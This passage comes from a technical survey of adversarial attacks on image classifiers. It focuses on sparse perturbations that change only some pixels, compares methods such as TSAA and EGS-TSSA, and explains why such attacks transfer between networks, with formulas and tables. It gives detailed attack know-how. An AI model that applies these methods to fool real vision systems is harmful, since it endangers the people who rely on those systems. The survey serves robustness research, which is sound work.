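Density is measured in pixels, and a colour pixel has three values. If the attacker must keep or restore all three together, keeping a strong value may mean also keeping two weak ones. With three independent Gaussian weights per pixel, keeping the best 39.26% of pixels retains only about 56% of the effect instead of 69%, and the overshoot needed rises from 1.44 to about 1.8.

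Neighbouring pixels are not independent either, which need not change the expected share but makes the result on any one image less predictable. With 89,401 independent pixels and ρ = 0.1, the victim's fall under the dense attack typically varies by about 4% around its mean. If the weights were identical within blocks of 16×16 pixels, there would be only about 349 independent blocks, and the variation would be about two thirds of the mean. The restored pixels could then include most of those that affected the victim's output most on one image and few of them on the next.

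The source's ranking may also be a poor guide to the victim. The Gaussian model assumes that the pixels with the largest source weights also have the largest average effect on the victim. If the size of a source weight reflects only quirks of that network, choosing the top 39% of pixels works no better on the victim than choosing them at random. The perturbation then retains 39% of the victim's fall but still 69% of the source's.

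The example also gives each model only one competing class. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that networks often agree on the correct class but disagree on the runner-up. If the source's runner-up for a photograph of a cat is "dog", the attack strengthens the evidence for a dog, which is less useful against a victim whose runner-up is "horse".

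Networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for such calculations to explain adversarial examples. The success of the one-step attack supports this argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the assumption. Many networks are linear within separate regions of the space of possible images, with a different slope in each region. In the test, an image and its gradient-sign version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but a straight line could still be a fair approximation if the many changes in slope are small.

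### When pixels affect one another

A changed pixel has the same effect in a linear model whatever happens to the others, but in a network two changes may strengthen or weaken each other. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) measure this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* with a quantity from game theory, the interaction between two units of a perturbation (pixels or small blocks). It is the effect of the two changes together minus the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the possible sets of other changes.

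For example, suppose changing one pixel lowers the margin by 3 on its own, and changing a second lowers it by 2. If both changes together lower it by 5, the interaction is 0, as in the linear example. If they lower it by 8, the interaction is 3, and restoring the second pixel raises the margin by 5 instead of 2. If they lower it by 4, the interaction is −1, and restoring the second pixel raises the margin by 1. Positive interactions therefore make pixels harder to remove from the perturbation than their separate effects suggest, and negative ones make them easier.

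Wang, Ren and colleagues compared perturbations of equal ℓ2 size, generating them on ResNets and testing them on DenseNets, or the reverse. Perturbations with larger average interactions on the source model transferred less well. They argue that strong cooperation between changes reflects overfitting to the source model. They also found that adjacent units interact far more than distant ones, which is another reason not to treat neighbouring pixels as independent.

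If the finding is right, perturbations that transfer well may also weaken least when pixels are removed, since their parts depend less on one another. This is only an inference, because Wang, Ren and colleagues measured interactions on the source model and did not test transfer after removing pixels.

They also turned the finding into an attack, by adding a penalty on interactions between the cells of a 16×16 grid to the iterated gradient-sign attack. Two later studies tested this attack independently, one of them Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. All three used ε = 16:

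| Study | Source model | Victim model | Plain attack | With momentum | With interaction penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Ren and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Wang, Ren and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Inception-v3 | 29.4% | 46.5% | 56.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 40.9% | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 12.2% | 27.6% | 34.4% |
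| Wang, Ge and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 36.2% |

Yu and colleagues confirmed a large gain over the plain attack, though success on the source model fell from 100% to 92.8%. The penalty also beat momentum on convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, but not on two less common kinds of network. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no difference between the penalty and momentum. They add such penalties to the momentum attack by default, so the penalty apparently added almost nothing. One possible reason is that momentum already reduces interactions, as Wang, Ren and colleagues argue. The benchmark also used 10 steps, whereas Wang, Ren and colleagues used 100.

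A gain from the penalty does not prove that lower interactions cause better transfer, since the penalty may change the perturbation in other ways. Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, tried to prove the link. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function, for which the interactions add up to δᵀHδ, where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The sum is zero if the loss is exactly linear. They also ignore the sign and clipping steps that most attacks use, and they rely on assumptions about how networks differ in their runner-up classes. Their argument makes the correlation plausible but does not establish it for networks in general.

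Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, looked at interactions between two image patches when most of the other patches are visible. They found that adversarial images with higher interactions of this kind transferred better when built on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but worse when built on Swin-T, a transformer.

Unlike the measure used by Wang, Ren and colleagues, theirs covers whole image patches instead of the changes alone, and it is positive when patches cooperate in favour of the correct label, not against it. The ResNet-18 result may therefore agree with the earlier finding, even though its sign seems opposite. The reversal on Swin-T is harder to reconcile with a general rule, although the test used only fifty images.

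Later work often assumes the correlation. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) derives lower interactions for its attack on models that combine images and text, and concludes from this that the attack will transfer better. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) uses the same premise to support its method.

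## Dense attacks cut down to fewer pixels

He and colleagues trained a sparse generator separately and inferred from it that dense perturbations contain redundant pixels. A more direct test would be to restrict a dense attack to fewer pixels and measure transfer again. Several studies have done something similar, but most also altered how much the remaining pixels changed.

### A dense perturbation for every image

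Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations, each a single pattern applied to all images. Their method disturbs a hidden layer, which lies between the image and the class scores. They expected a large disturbance there to carry through the later layers and change the label.

For a small perturbation δ, the layer's output changes by roughly Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each output changes with each colour value. The attack looks for the δ that makes Jδ largest over a batch of images while no colour value changes by more than a set bound. For 64 images and one layer of VGG-19, J would take about 30 terabytes to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore used power iteration, which needs only products with J:

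1. Start from a random δ and compute Jδ.
2. Multiply the result by the transpose of J. This gives a number d for each colour value, which measures how much changing that value adds to the disturbance.
3. Replace each d by its sign, +1 or −1, to get the new δ.
4. Repeat until δ settles, then multiply it by the bound, which was 10.

(The full method also raises the outputs from step 1 to a power, which sets how much the largest ones count.)

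Suppose the layer has two outputs, the image has four colour values, and the rows of J are (3, 1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, 1, 0). The iteration converges to δ = (1, 1, 1, −1), which changes the outputs by 5 and 4, a disturbance with an ℓ2 size of 6.4. The values of d are 19, 13, 4 and −5, so the changes to the first two colour values contribute most to the disturbance. Step 3 still changes all four by the same amount, which makes the perturbation dense.

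The best pattern for VGG-19, built from only 64 images, changed that network's label on 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images. It also changed VGG-16's label on 60% of them and ResNet-50's on 47%, more than the patterns built on those networks did (52% and 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns transfer because they resemble edges, which most networks learn to detect.

### Keeping only the largest entries

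Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, added a truncation to this method. After step 2, the attack keeps the k largest values of d and sets the others to zero. It lowers k gradually over the iterations, because truncated power iteration is only guaranteed to work from a good starting point.

In the small example, k = 2 gives δ = (1, 1, 0, 0). The outputs change by 4 and 3, a disturbance of 5, so half the entries produce 78% of the dense effect. If the attacker doubles the two nonzero changes, the disturbance rises to 10, well above that of the dense perturbation.

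Kuvshinova and colleagues fitted each pattern to 256 images and changed at most 5% of the pixels. They report that this caused no loss of fooling rate compared with the dense version, and in fact a large gain. In the table, each cell gives the rate for the dense pattern and then for the sparse one, in per cent:

| Built on | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | EfficientNet-B3 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
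| DenseNet-161 | 34.3 / 89.1 (source) | 90.1 / 55.3 | 17.3 / 83.9 | 7.7 / 8.9 | 26.3 / 17.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 30.8 / 93.9 | 27.9 / 85.0 (source) | 27.3 / 98.0 | 11.6 / 14.7 | 19.0 / 58.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.1 / 90.1 | 11.5 / 60.7 | 50.1 / 94.6 (source) | 8.9 / 9.7 | 10.2 / 23.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12.2 / 75.8 | 9.8 / 41.0 | 14.3 / 76.7 | 13.5 / 15.2 (source) | 8.6 / 29.8 |
| ViT | 23.9 / 77.3 | 14.3 / 63.7 | 28.3 / 98.3 | 8.5 / 10.2 | 26.0 / 52.5 (source) |

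Across all nine networks in the study, the sparse pattern transferred better for 61 of the 72 pairs of source and victim.

However, the sparse attack could change a colour value by up to 255, and the dense one by only 10. If all three colour values change in each affected pixel, the RMS change can reach 57 for the sparse attack, or about 29 on a mid-grey image, compared with 10 for the dense one. The sparse perturbations were therefore probably much larger overall, so we cannot conclude from the table that the other 95% of the pixels were redundant. Kuvshinova and colleagues acknowledge that sparse attacks need larger changes to work well.

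Another of their tests is fairer, though they designed it for a different purpose. They lowered k until the sparse pattern fooled its source model about as often as the dense one did, which took between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels on four convolutional networks. The RMS change is then at most 13 to 19, or about 7 to 10 on a mid-grey image, which is close to the dense pattern's 10. A few hundred large changes worked about as well as small changes everywhere with a similar total size. This result applies to the source models, while the transfer rates in the table come from the 5% patterns.

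It is also unclear how much the transfer depends on which pixels the attack picks. Kuvshinova and colleagues note that the patterns built on EfficientNets look more like white noise than the others. The pattern built on EfficientNet-B3 fooled that network on only 15.2% of images, but fooled ResNet-101 on 76.7% and DenseNet-161 on 75.8%. These two networks may simply be vulnerable to extreme values scattered over 5% of an image. Repeating Modas and colleagues' control with random extreme changes to 5% of pixels would show how much more often the attack fools them than random noise does.

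The arrangement of the changed pixels also matters. When Kuvshinova and colleagues grouped the changes into blocks of 8×8 pixels and kept the total at 5%, the rate on the source model fell from 89.1% to 64.8% for DenseNet-161 and from 52.5% to 14.5% for ViT.

The Inception-v3 column should be read with caution because most of the patterns were made for 224×224-pixel images. They covered only 56% of the area of this network's larger images, with zeros around them. The dense patterns from DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152 still fooled Inception-v3 on about 90% of images, three times as often as its own dense pattern did. The paper does not explain this.

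*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) describes another universal attack, DEceit, whose transfer "only slightly changes" with its sparsity setting. Judging by their labels, one version changes 5,000 pixels of a 224×224 image and another changes all 50,176, both with a bound of 10. If so, this is some evidence that a universal perturbation can leave out most of its pixels and transfer about as well, even when the remaining changes stay small.

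### Weakening the least important noise

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Sparse Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Dropout*, modified the iterated gradient-sign attack and several stronger versions of it. Their method has one part that acts during the attack and another that acts on the finished perturbation:

1. At each of ten steps, compute the gradient and add the momentum from earlier steps.
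2. Take the quarter of the entries with the smallest absolute values, pick some of them at random and set them to zero. Those colour values do not change in this step, though they may change in later ones.
3. Move the other values by 1.6 in the direction of the gradient's sign, up to ε = 16.
4. After the last step, multiply the perturbation by a mask that weakens it wherever the source model pays little attention.

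LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, produces the mask by giving each location a score m for how much it supports the correct class. The attack keeps the full change at the 75% of pixels with the highest scores and multiplies the change at the others by 4m(1 − m). At m = 0.1 this factor is 0.36, so a change of 16 shrinks to 5.8. Only pixels with scores very close to zero return to their original values. Despite its name, the method mostly weakens the noise and sets no limit on the number of changed pixels.

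Zhao and colleagues built the perturbations on Inception-v3 from 1,000 images. They tested them on four ordinary networks and on four adversarially trained ones, which had seen perturbed images during training and are harder to fool. The table gives the mean transfer rate over each group, without and then with the method:

| Attack | ℓ2 size | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
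| Iterated gradient-sign | 10.19 → 8.45 | 20.5% → 19.1% | 9.2% → 7.8% |
| With momentum | 23.49 → 19.88 | 40.6% → 38.4% | 16.8% → 15.9% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 22.87 → 19.56 | 62.6% → 59.0% | 35.0% → 34.8% |
| RI-FGSM, the strongest of the six tested | 23.94 → 20.32 | 77.6% → 74.1% | 45.0% → 45.3% |

According to Zhao and colleagues, the noise fell by 8.32% on average over the six attacks, while success on adversarially trained models fell by only 0.34 percentage points. The 8.32% measures distortion, not the number of pixels perturbed. It matches the average of three of their results: a 15.5% fall in ℓ2 size and improvements of about 7 and 3 points in two scores of how similar the image looks to the original.

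Either way, the cut is small. If the noise were equally strong at every pixel, removing it from about 29% of them would reduce its ℓ2 size by 15.5%. TSAA, by contrast, left 61% of the pixels unchanged even at its highest density in the comparison with dense generators.

Transfer also falls somewhat more than the reported average. Zhao and colleagues give an average fall of 2.27 points on ordinary networks, but this appears to include the source model, where success barely changed. Over the four victim models alone, the fall is about 2.8 points. On adversarially trained models, the weakest attack lost 1.4 of its 9.2 points, while the two strongest gained slightly.

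Raising ε from 16 to 20 more than made up for the loss. For the momentum attack, mean transfer to the ordinary victims rose to 45.3%, compared with 40.6% for the unmodified attack at ε = 16. The perturbation's ℓ2 size was about 5% larger than the unmodified attack's. This fits the worked example with two linear classifiers, in which moving some of the change from weak pixels to strong ones makes a perturbation more efficient. Running the unmodified attack at ε = 17 would have made the sizes nearly equal and the comparison cleaner.

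To test whether the choice of pixels matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced each part of the method with a random selection of the same size. Replacing the attention map with a random choice lowered the momentum attack's mean transfer to ordinary victims from 38.4% to 31.6%. Discarding random gradients instead of weak ones lowered it to 22.9%. The second drop may be larger because setting an entry to zero also erases its accumulated momentum, which does little harm when the entry is small. Some changes are clearly much more dispensable than others, and the source model's gradients and attention map help identify the dispensable ones.

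### Foreground, background and the number of pixels

Zhao and colleagues also applied the momentum attack to only part of the image:

| Region changed | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201 | DPN-98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreground | 100% | 26.6% | 56.8% | 35.9% | 28.8% |
| Background | 20.4% | 5.1% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Whole image | 100% | 30.2% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 33.1% |

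The foreground noise alone was enough to fool the source model on every image. Removing the background noise lowered mean transfer to the victim models from 40.6% to 37.0%, even though that noise rarely fooled them by itself. It can still change the label on images where the foreground noise falls just short. The result also depends on how much of the image counts as foreground, which is three quarters of the pixels if Zhao and colleagues used the same cut-off as in their mask.

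Zhao and colleagues then varied the share of attacked pixels for the attack with variance tuning and measured transfer to the same four victim models. Transfer rose with the number of pixels, but more slowly above 60%. At 80%, the attack did about as well as the unmodified dense one. The perturbation's ℓ2 size kept rising steadily, so the last pixels added noise but little transfer. They conclude that redundant perturbation exists "in a sense".

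The Gaussian version of the linear example gives a similar curve. Keeping the 80% of pixels with the largest weights preserves 97% of the effect, and keeping 60% preserves 87%. The agreement is loose, because Zhao and colleagues ranked pixels by attention rather than weight, but in both cases removing the first fifth of the pixels barely weakens the attack. Neither result implies that an attacker could remove most of the pixels with so little loss.

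Li, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive momentum variance for attention-guided sparse adversarial attacks*, cut the number of pixels further. They too used an attention map to choose pixels, and they studied how success varies with the number of pixels when the strength of each change is limited. They report significantly better transfer than other attacks on ImageNet while changing only about 50% of the pixels.

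Li and colleagues also changed how the attack finds its direction, so that increase does not come from sparsity alone. They stabilised the momentum with information from earlier steps and from points further ahead, and refined the perturbation to reduce overfitting to the source model. As with TSAA and the dense generators, measuring redundancy would require running the same attack at 50% and at 100%.

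### Removing pixels from a finished perturbation

The simplest test would return the pixels changed by a finished dense perturbation to their original values in stages, leave the remaining changes as they are, and measure transfer at each stage. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Lin and colleagues' 2025 attack starts from a dense perturbation but enlarges the changes it keeps. Zhao and colleagues' mask comes closest because it acts on a finished perturbation without enlarging the remaining changes, but they combined it with gradient dropout and, at most of the affected pixels, weakened the change instead of removing it.

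Song and Jung instead added pixels to a sparse attack from GPG, a generator that builds on TSAA. From one pass through the training images to the next, GPG stopped changing about a third of its pixels and switched to others. Song and Jung added the dropped pixels back, using GPG's current colour changes for them. After the final pass, this raised the density from 11.7% to 16.1% and mean transfer to ten victims from 21.0% to 27.4%. Adding the same number of random pixels raised transfer by only 0.9 points.

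The generator had therefore dropped pixels that were still useful against other classifiers. At a density of 12%, few of the pixels that training discards seem redundant against those classifiers, whereas Zhao and colleagues could remove a fifth of a dense perturbation with almost no loss of effectiveness.

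## Confining changes to regions the classifier uses

In Song and Jung's experiment, restoring the dropped pixels helped transfer far more than adding random ones, so the location of the changes must matter as well as their number. Ming and colleagues had already used this idea in their 2024 attack, EGS-TSSA, which extends TSAA by steering the changes towards regions that matter to the source model's classification. They argue that most sparse attacks limit how many pixels change and by how much but ignore where, and that this reduces transfer.

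The reasoning is that different classifiers probably rely on many of the same parts of an image. If two networks both recognise a dog by its head, changes to the head should disturb both. TSAA's generator was not guided towards such regions, and it placed its changes near the border of the image when the source classifier was ResNet-50.

### Scoring blocks of the image

EGS-TSSA ranks the regions of each image by using the source model's features:

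1. Run the clean image through the source model and record the feature maps of a middle layer. Each map, or channel, gives the strength of one learned pattern at each position.
2. For each channel, add up the gradients of the class score over all positions. The total is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and enlarge the result to the size of the image. This gives an importance value for each pixel.
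4. Divide the image into square blocks, and score each block by the square root of the sum of its squared importance values.
5. Keep the 60% of blocks with the highest scores.

The blocks are 13×13 pixels for Inception-v3 and 8×8 for ResNet-50, so the attack keeps about 317 of 529 blocks or 470 of 784.

The first three steps follow Grad-CAM, except that the paper's formula keeps negative importance values, which Grad-CAM normally sets to zero. Squaring then makes them count as much as positive values of the same size, so blocks with strong evidence against the class can rank above blocks with evidence for it. Suppose two channels have weights of 3 and −1. A pixel with features of 2 and 1 in those channels has an importance of 5, and a pixel with features of 0 and 4 has an importance of −4. A block of four pixels with importance −4 scores 8, while a block with two pixels at 5 and two at 0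 scores about 7.1.

The block mask still leaves many pixels for the generator to select from. At a density of 14%, the generator changes about a quarter of the pixels in the kept blocks.

Ming and colleagues fix the share of blocks rather than adding a penalty on their number. They explain in their supplement that gradient descent mixes such a penalty with the one on individual pixels. One penalty may push a whole block to zero, and a step on the other may then make some of its pixels nonzero again. Choosing the blocks beforehand avoids this, and the pixel penalty then needs to act only within them.

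### Hard and soft versions

The generator has the same basic design as TSAA's, but rounding sets a pixel's mask value ϱ to 1 only if ϱ exceeds 0.5 and the pixel lies in a kept block. As in TSAA, each training step rounds the mask values of a random selection of pixels and leaves the others fractional.

The loss has the same three parts as TSAA's, with λ₁ as the weight of the penalty on changed pixels. The hard and soft versions differ only in the term that keeps ϱ close to the rounded mask m. With c equal to one in the kept blocks and zero elsewhere, it is

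hard: ‖c ⊙ (ϱ − m)‖²

soft: ‖c ⊙ (ϱ − m)‖² + ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ϱ‖²

For example, suppose two pixels in a kept block have ϱ values of 0.9 and 0.3, and two in a discarded block have values of 0.8 and 0.2. After rounding, only the first pixel has a mask value of one. The hard loss is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The soft loss adds 0.8² + 0.2² for the discarded block, for a total of 0.78.

Ming and colleagues say the soft version can place changes outside the kept blocks more freely, and its changes look more spread out in their pictures. Judging by the formulas, the hard version should be freer, because its loss ignores ϱ outside those blocks while the soft loss pushes ϱ towards zero there. Song and Jung say the attack also applies the block mask to the generator's output, which would prevent changes outside the kept blocks in both versions.

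The soft loss may have a different advantage because it discourages the generator from depending on changes that disappear when the attack rounds every pixel. During training, a pixel in a discarded block can still change if the random selection leaves it fractional, and a generator trained with the hard loss can come to depend on such changes.

### Why training needs two stages

Applying a strong pixel penalty from the start of training makes the perturbation vanish within a few steps. If an untrained mask for a 299×299 image has an average value of 0.5, its entries sum to about 44,700, so a λ₁ of 0.001 would add about 45 to the loss. The generator can reduce the loss much faster by switching pixels off than by learning to fool the classifier. Once every mask value is zero, the proposed colour changes no longer affect the image, so the decoder that produces them gets no useful gradient.

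Ming and colleagues therefore set λ₁, the weight of the pixel penalty, to zero in the first stage and give the term that ties ϱ to the mask only a small weight. This lets the generator search for effective positions without a penalty on their number. In the second stage, they turn on the pixel penalty and greatly increase the weight of the other term. Without the first stage, the overall loss barely changed during training.

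### Transfer at the same density

Ming and colleagues used TSAA's 5,000 test images and adjusted the penalties to match its density. With ε = 10, they report:

| Source model | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 14.47% | 87.72% (source) | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% | 41.56% |
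| Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA, hard | 14.43% | 92.14% (source) | 45.42% | 54.56% | 35.70% | 45.23% |
| Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA, soft | 14.14% | 91.66% (source) | 47.42% | 57.16% | 39.26% | 47.95% |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 10.52% | 9.20% | 72.90% (source) | 39.48% | 51.18% | 33.29% |
| ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA, hard | 10.48% | 14.70% | 84.52% (source) | 57.54% | 39.90% | 37.38% |
| ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA, soft | 10.52% | 14.78% | 91.26% (source) | 57.66% | 44.86% | 39.10% |

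With Inception-v3 as the source, the soft version transferred better than TSAA to all three victims, though by only two points to ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 as the source, its mean was higher only because transfer to VGG-16 rose by 18 points. The mean over the other two victims fell from 30.2% to 29.8%, because transfer fell by six points on DenseNet-161 and rose by slightly less on Inception-v3. Ming and colleagues suggest that the new pattern of changes suits VGG-16 better than DenseNet-161.

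The gains were smaller at ε = 255, where both attacks change about half a percent of the pixels. The soft version raised mean transfer from 65.31% to 67.20% with Inception-v3 as the source and from 57.35% to 62.05% with ResNet-50. Nearly all of the ResNet-50 gain came from transfer to Inception-v3, and transfer to VGG-16 fell by three percentage points.

Because the densities match, extra pixels cannot explain these gains. But the attacks differ in training as well as location. EGS-TSSA trains in two stages, and it fools its source model more often than TSAA does, by 18 points for ResNet-50 at ε = 10. Some of the improvement in transfer may come from better training. Ming and colleagues do not report results for a generator trained in two stages without the block mask, which would separate the two effects.

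Song and Jung come closer to doing so. In their rerun with ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 10, TSAA also had an initial phase without a sparsity penalty. EGS-TSSA still transferred better to all five convolutional networks, with a mean of 29.24% compared with 25.23% for TSAA, at a slightly lower density. On DenseNet-161, it reached 32.16% compared with 28.71% for TSAA. EGS-TSSA's lower transfer to DenseNet-161 in the original comparison may therefore reflect an unusually good result for He and colleagues' generator on that network. However, Song and Jung found that the mask no longer helped once they controlled the density during training.

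### Where the changes fall

Ming and colleagues ranked the blocks of each image by importance and divided them into ten equal regions. With Inception-v3 as the source, TSAA placed many of its changes in the more important regions, and EGS-TSSA placed a larger share there. With ResNet-50, EGS-TSSA almost reversed the distribution, moving changes from the border to regions relevant to the classification. As a result, the perturbations built on the two source models fell in more similar regions.

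They then applied the changes from one region at a time and measured how often each set succeeded. EGS-TSSA's changes in important regions contributed more than those elsewhere. Judging by the scales of the charts, the changes from any single region succeeded on no more than about 20% of images with Inception-v3 as the source, or 10% with ResNet-50. The full perturbations succeeded far more often, so they depend on changes in several regions.

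This test does not show that a change in an important region is more effective than one elsewhere. EGS-TSSA puts more changed pixels in the important regions, which would raise their success rate even if every pixel had the same effect. Comparing equal numbers of changed pixels would remove this problem. Zhao and colleagues' control with a dense attack is more informative, because replacing their attention map with a random selection of the same size lowered transfer by about seven points.

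Tests on image segmentation also suggest that moving the changes away from the border helps. Ming and colleagues applied the perturbations built at ε = 255 to three segmentation networks, which label every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The overlap between the predicted and true areas averaged 64.63% on clean images. With ResNet-50 as the source, TSAA reduced the overlap to 53.03% and EGS-TSSA to 43.50%. With Inception-v3, where the block mask had changed the locations less, the results were much closer, at 37.90% for TSAA and 36.51% for EGS-TSSA.

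The wrong labels changed as well. At ε = 10 with ResNet-50 as the source, TSAA made all four classifiers favour "jigsaw puzzle". Ming and colleagues found no such shared label for EGS-TSSA. The most common label was "bubble" on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, "strainer" on DenseNet-161 and "sea slug" on Inception-v3, and none accounted for more than about a fifth of the images. They conclude that the attack mainly destroys the features that support the correct class. But with Inception-v3 as the source, "spider web" was even more dominant than with TSAA, so the block mask does not always make the wrong labels more varied.

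### Forcing one particular label

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the victim model has to output the specific wrong label the attacker chose. He et al. tested two randomly chosen target classes, "vulture" and "bubble", with Inception-v3 as the source and ε = 255. TSAA made the source model output "vulture" on 34.28% of images, but the rate was only 0.10% on ResNet-50, 0.08% on VGG-16 and 0.40% on DenseNet-161. The two lowest rates correspond to five and four of the 5,000 images. A random ImageNet sample of this size would contain about five real vultures, so if the test included them, the attack may have had no effect on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

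TSAA did better with "bubble", and Ming and colleagues used this class for their own comparison:

| Source model | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | PGD₀ | 0.56% | 0.00% (source) | 2.25% | 6.50% | 0.38% | 3.04% |
| Inception-v3 | GreedyFool | 0.42% | 99.90% (source) | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
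| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 0.55% | 35.38% (source) | 10.38% | 9.08% | 3.66% | 7.71% |
| Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA | 0.54% | 54.34% (source) | 34.68% | 53.72% | 24.54% | 37.65% |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 0.64% | 0.42% | 12.64% (source) | 10.90% | 8.10% | 6.47% |
| ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA | 0.64% | 2.22% | 63.18% (source) | 30.48% | 19.06% | 17.25% |

With Inception-v3 as the source, EGS-TSSA transferred almost five times as well as TSAA while changing about the same number of pixels, roughly 480 per image. The gain was much larger than in the untargeted tests.

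With ResNet-50 as the source model, mean transfer rose from 6.47% to 17.25%, but success on the source itself rose even more, from 12.64% to 63.18%. TSAA had apparently not learned the task well on that network, so better training could account for much of the gain in transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source, transfer improved much more than source success, which is harder to explain by better training alone.

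"Bubble" may also be an unusually easy target. The source model never gave this label to images perturbed by PGD₀, yet VGG-16 gave it to 6.50% of them, so VGG-16 evidently classifies scattered extreme changes as bubbles fairly often. TSAA's rate of 9.08% is only slightly higher. EGS-TSSA's 53.72% is much higher, but Ming and colleagues did not report results for "vulture" or any other target. TSAA had nearly the same success rate on the source model for "bubble" and "vulture", but its transfer rates were very different, so the results for "bubble" are a poor guide to the other 998 classes.

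He and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how similar two models' decision boundaries are around the target class. They did not investigate which classes make good targets.

### Transfer to vision Transformers

Ming and colleagues also tested their untargeted ε = 255 perturbations on four small vision Transformers:

| Source model | Attack | ViT-S/32 | DeiT-T/16 | PiT-T | LeViT-128 | Mean transfer rate |
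| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 25.88% | 13.04% | 15.98% | 10.70% | 16.40% |
| Inception-v3 | EGS-TSSA | 32.18% | 13.20% | 16.82% | 11.54% | 18.44% |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 23.54% | 9.04% | 8.00% | 5.14% | 11.43% |
| ResNet-50 | EGS-TSSA | 28.72% | 9.60% | 9.22% | 8.76% | 14.08% |

At the same bound, EGS-TSSA's mean transfer rates to convolutional networks were 67.20% and 62.05%, more than three times its mean rates on Transformers. Its lead over TSAA was only two to three points. With Inception-v3 as the source, about three quarters of that lead came from ViT-S/32, and the lead on each of the other three models was less than one point.

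Ming and colleagues suggest that perturbations which transfer well between convolutional networks form continuous structures, and that Transformers may break these up by cutting the image into patches. They did not test this explanation, and their results give it mixed support. ViT-S/32 uses 32×32-pixel patches, which cut through fewer structures than the 16×16 patches of DeiT-T/16, and it was easier to fool than DeiT-T/16. But LeViT-128 was the hardest to fool with EGS-TSSA, even though it applies convolutional layers before its attention layers. The networks were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of patches.

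Resizing is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in transfer to Transformers. Ming and colleagues had to shrink the Inception-v3 images to 224×224 for the Transformers, which could blur isolated changes, but the ResNet-50 images were already that size and transferred even less well. Nakka and Alahi's dense attack also transferred far less well to Transformers, so the drop is not specific to sparse attacks. Song and Jung saw low rates for both kinds of sparse attack at ε = 10.

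Experiments with adversarial squares, small areas in which the attacker can change every pixel by any amount, offer indirect evidence about the patch grid. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked DeiT-Small with a 16×16 square. The attack fooled the network on 61.5% of images when the square covered exactly one input patch, and on 47.9% when they placed it at random and it could overlap several. A finished square still worked on less than 0.3% of images after they moved it by one pixel, and on about 8% after they moved it by 16 pixels, onto another patch.

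The patch grid therefore affects how well a perturbation works on a Transformer. But Gu and colleagues, who built these squares using the Transformer itself, found that the squares hardly transferred to other models, whether or not they lined up with the grid.

Attacks can also succeed when their changes cross patch boundaries. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) tried squares that covered one patch and squares centred on the corner where four patches meet. They searched over many positions and optimised the most promising squares for longer. Both kinds reduced DeiT-Small's accuracy on 1,000 images to zero. Like Gu and colleagues, they optimised the changes against the Transformer, so the result does not show whether patch boundaries weaken perturbations built on a convolutional network. Testing one set of such perturbations on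 Transformers that differ only in patch size would address this more directly.

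## Controlling pixel density during training

In TSAA and EGS-TSSA, the weight of a penalty determines the density, so an attacker learns how many pixels a generator changes only after training it. Song and Jung point out that the relation between weight and density differs between attacks and shifts during training. Their method, density feedback control (DFC), measures the density after each pass through the training images and adjusts the weight to bring the density towards a chosen value. They published it in November 2026 with a transfer test covering seven existing attacks and ten victim models.

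### Training with a fixed penalty

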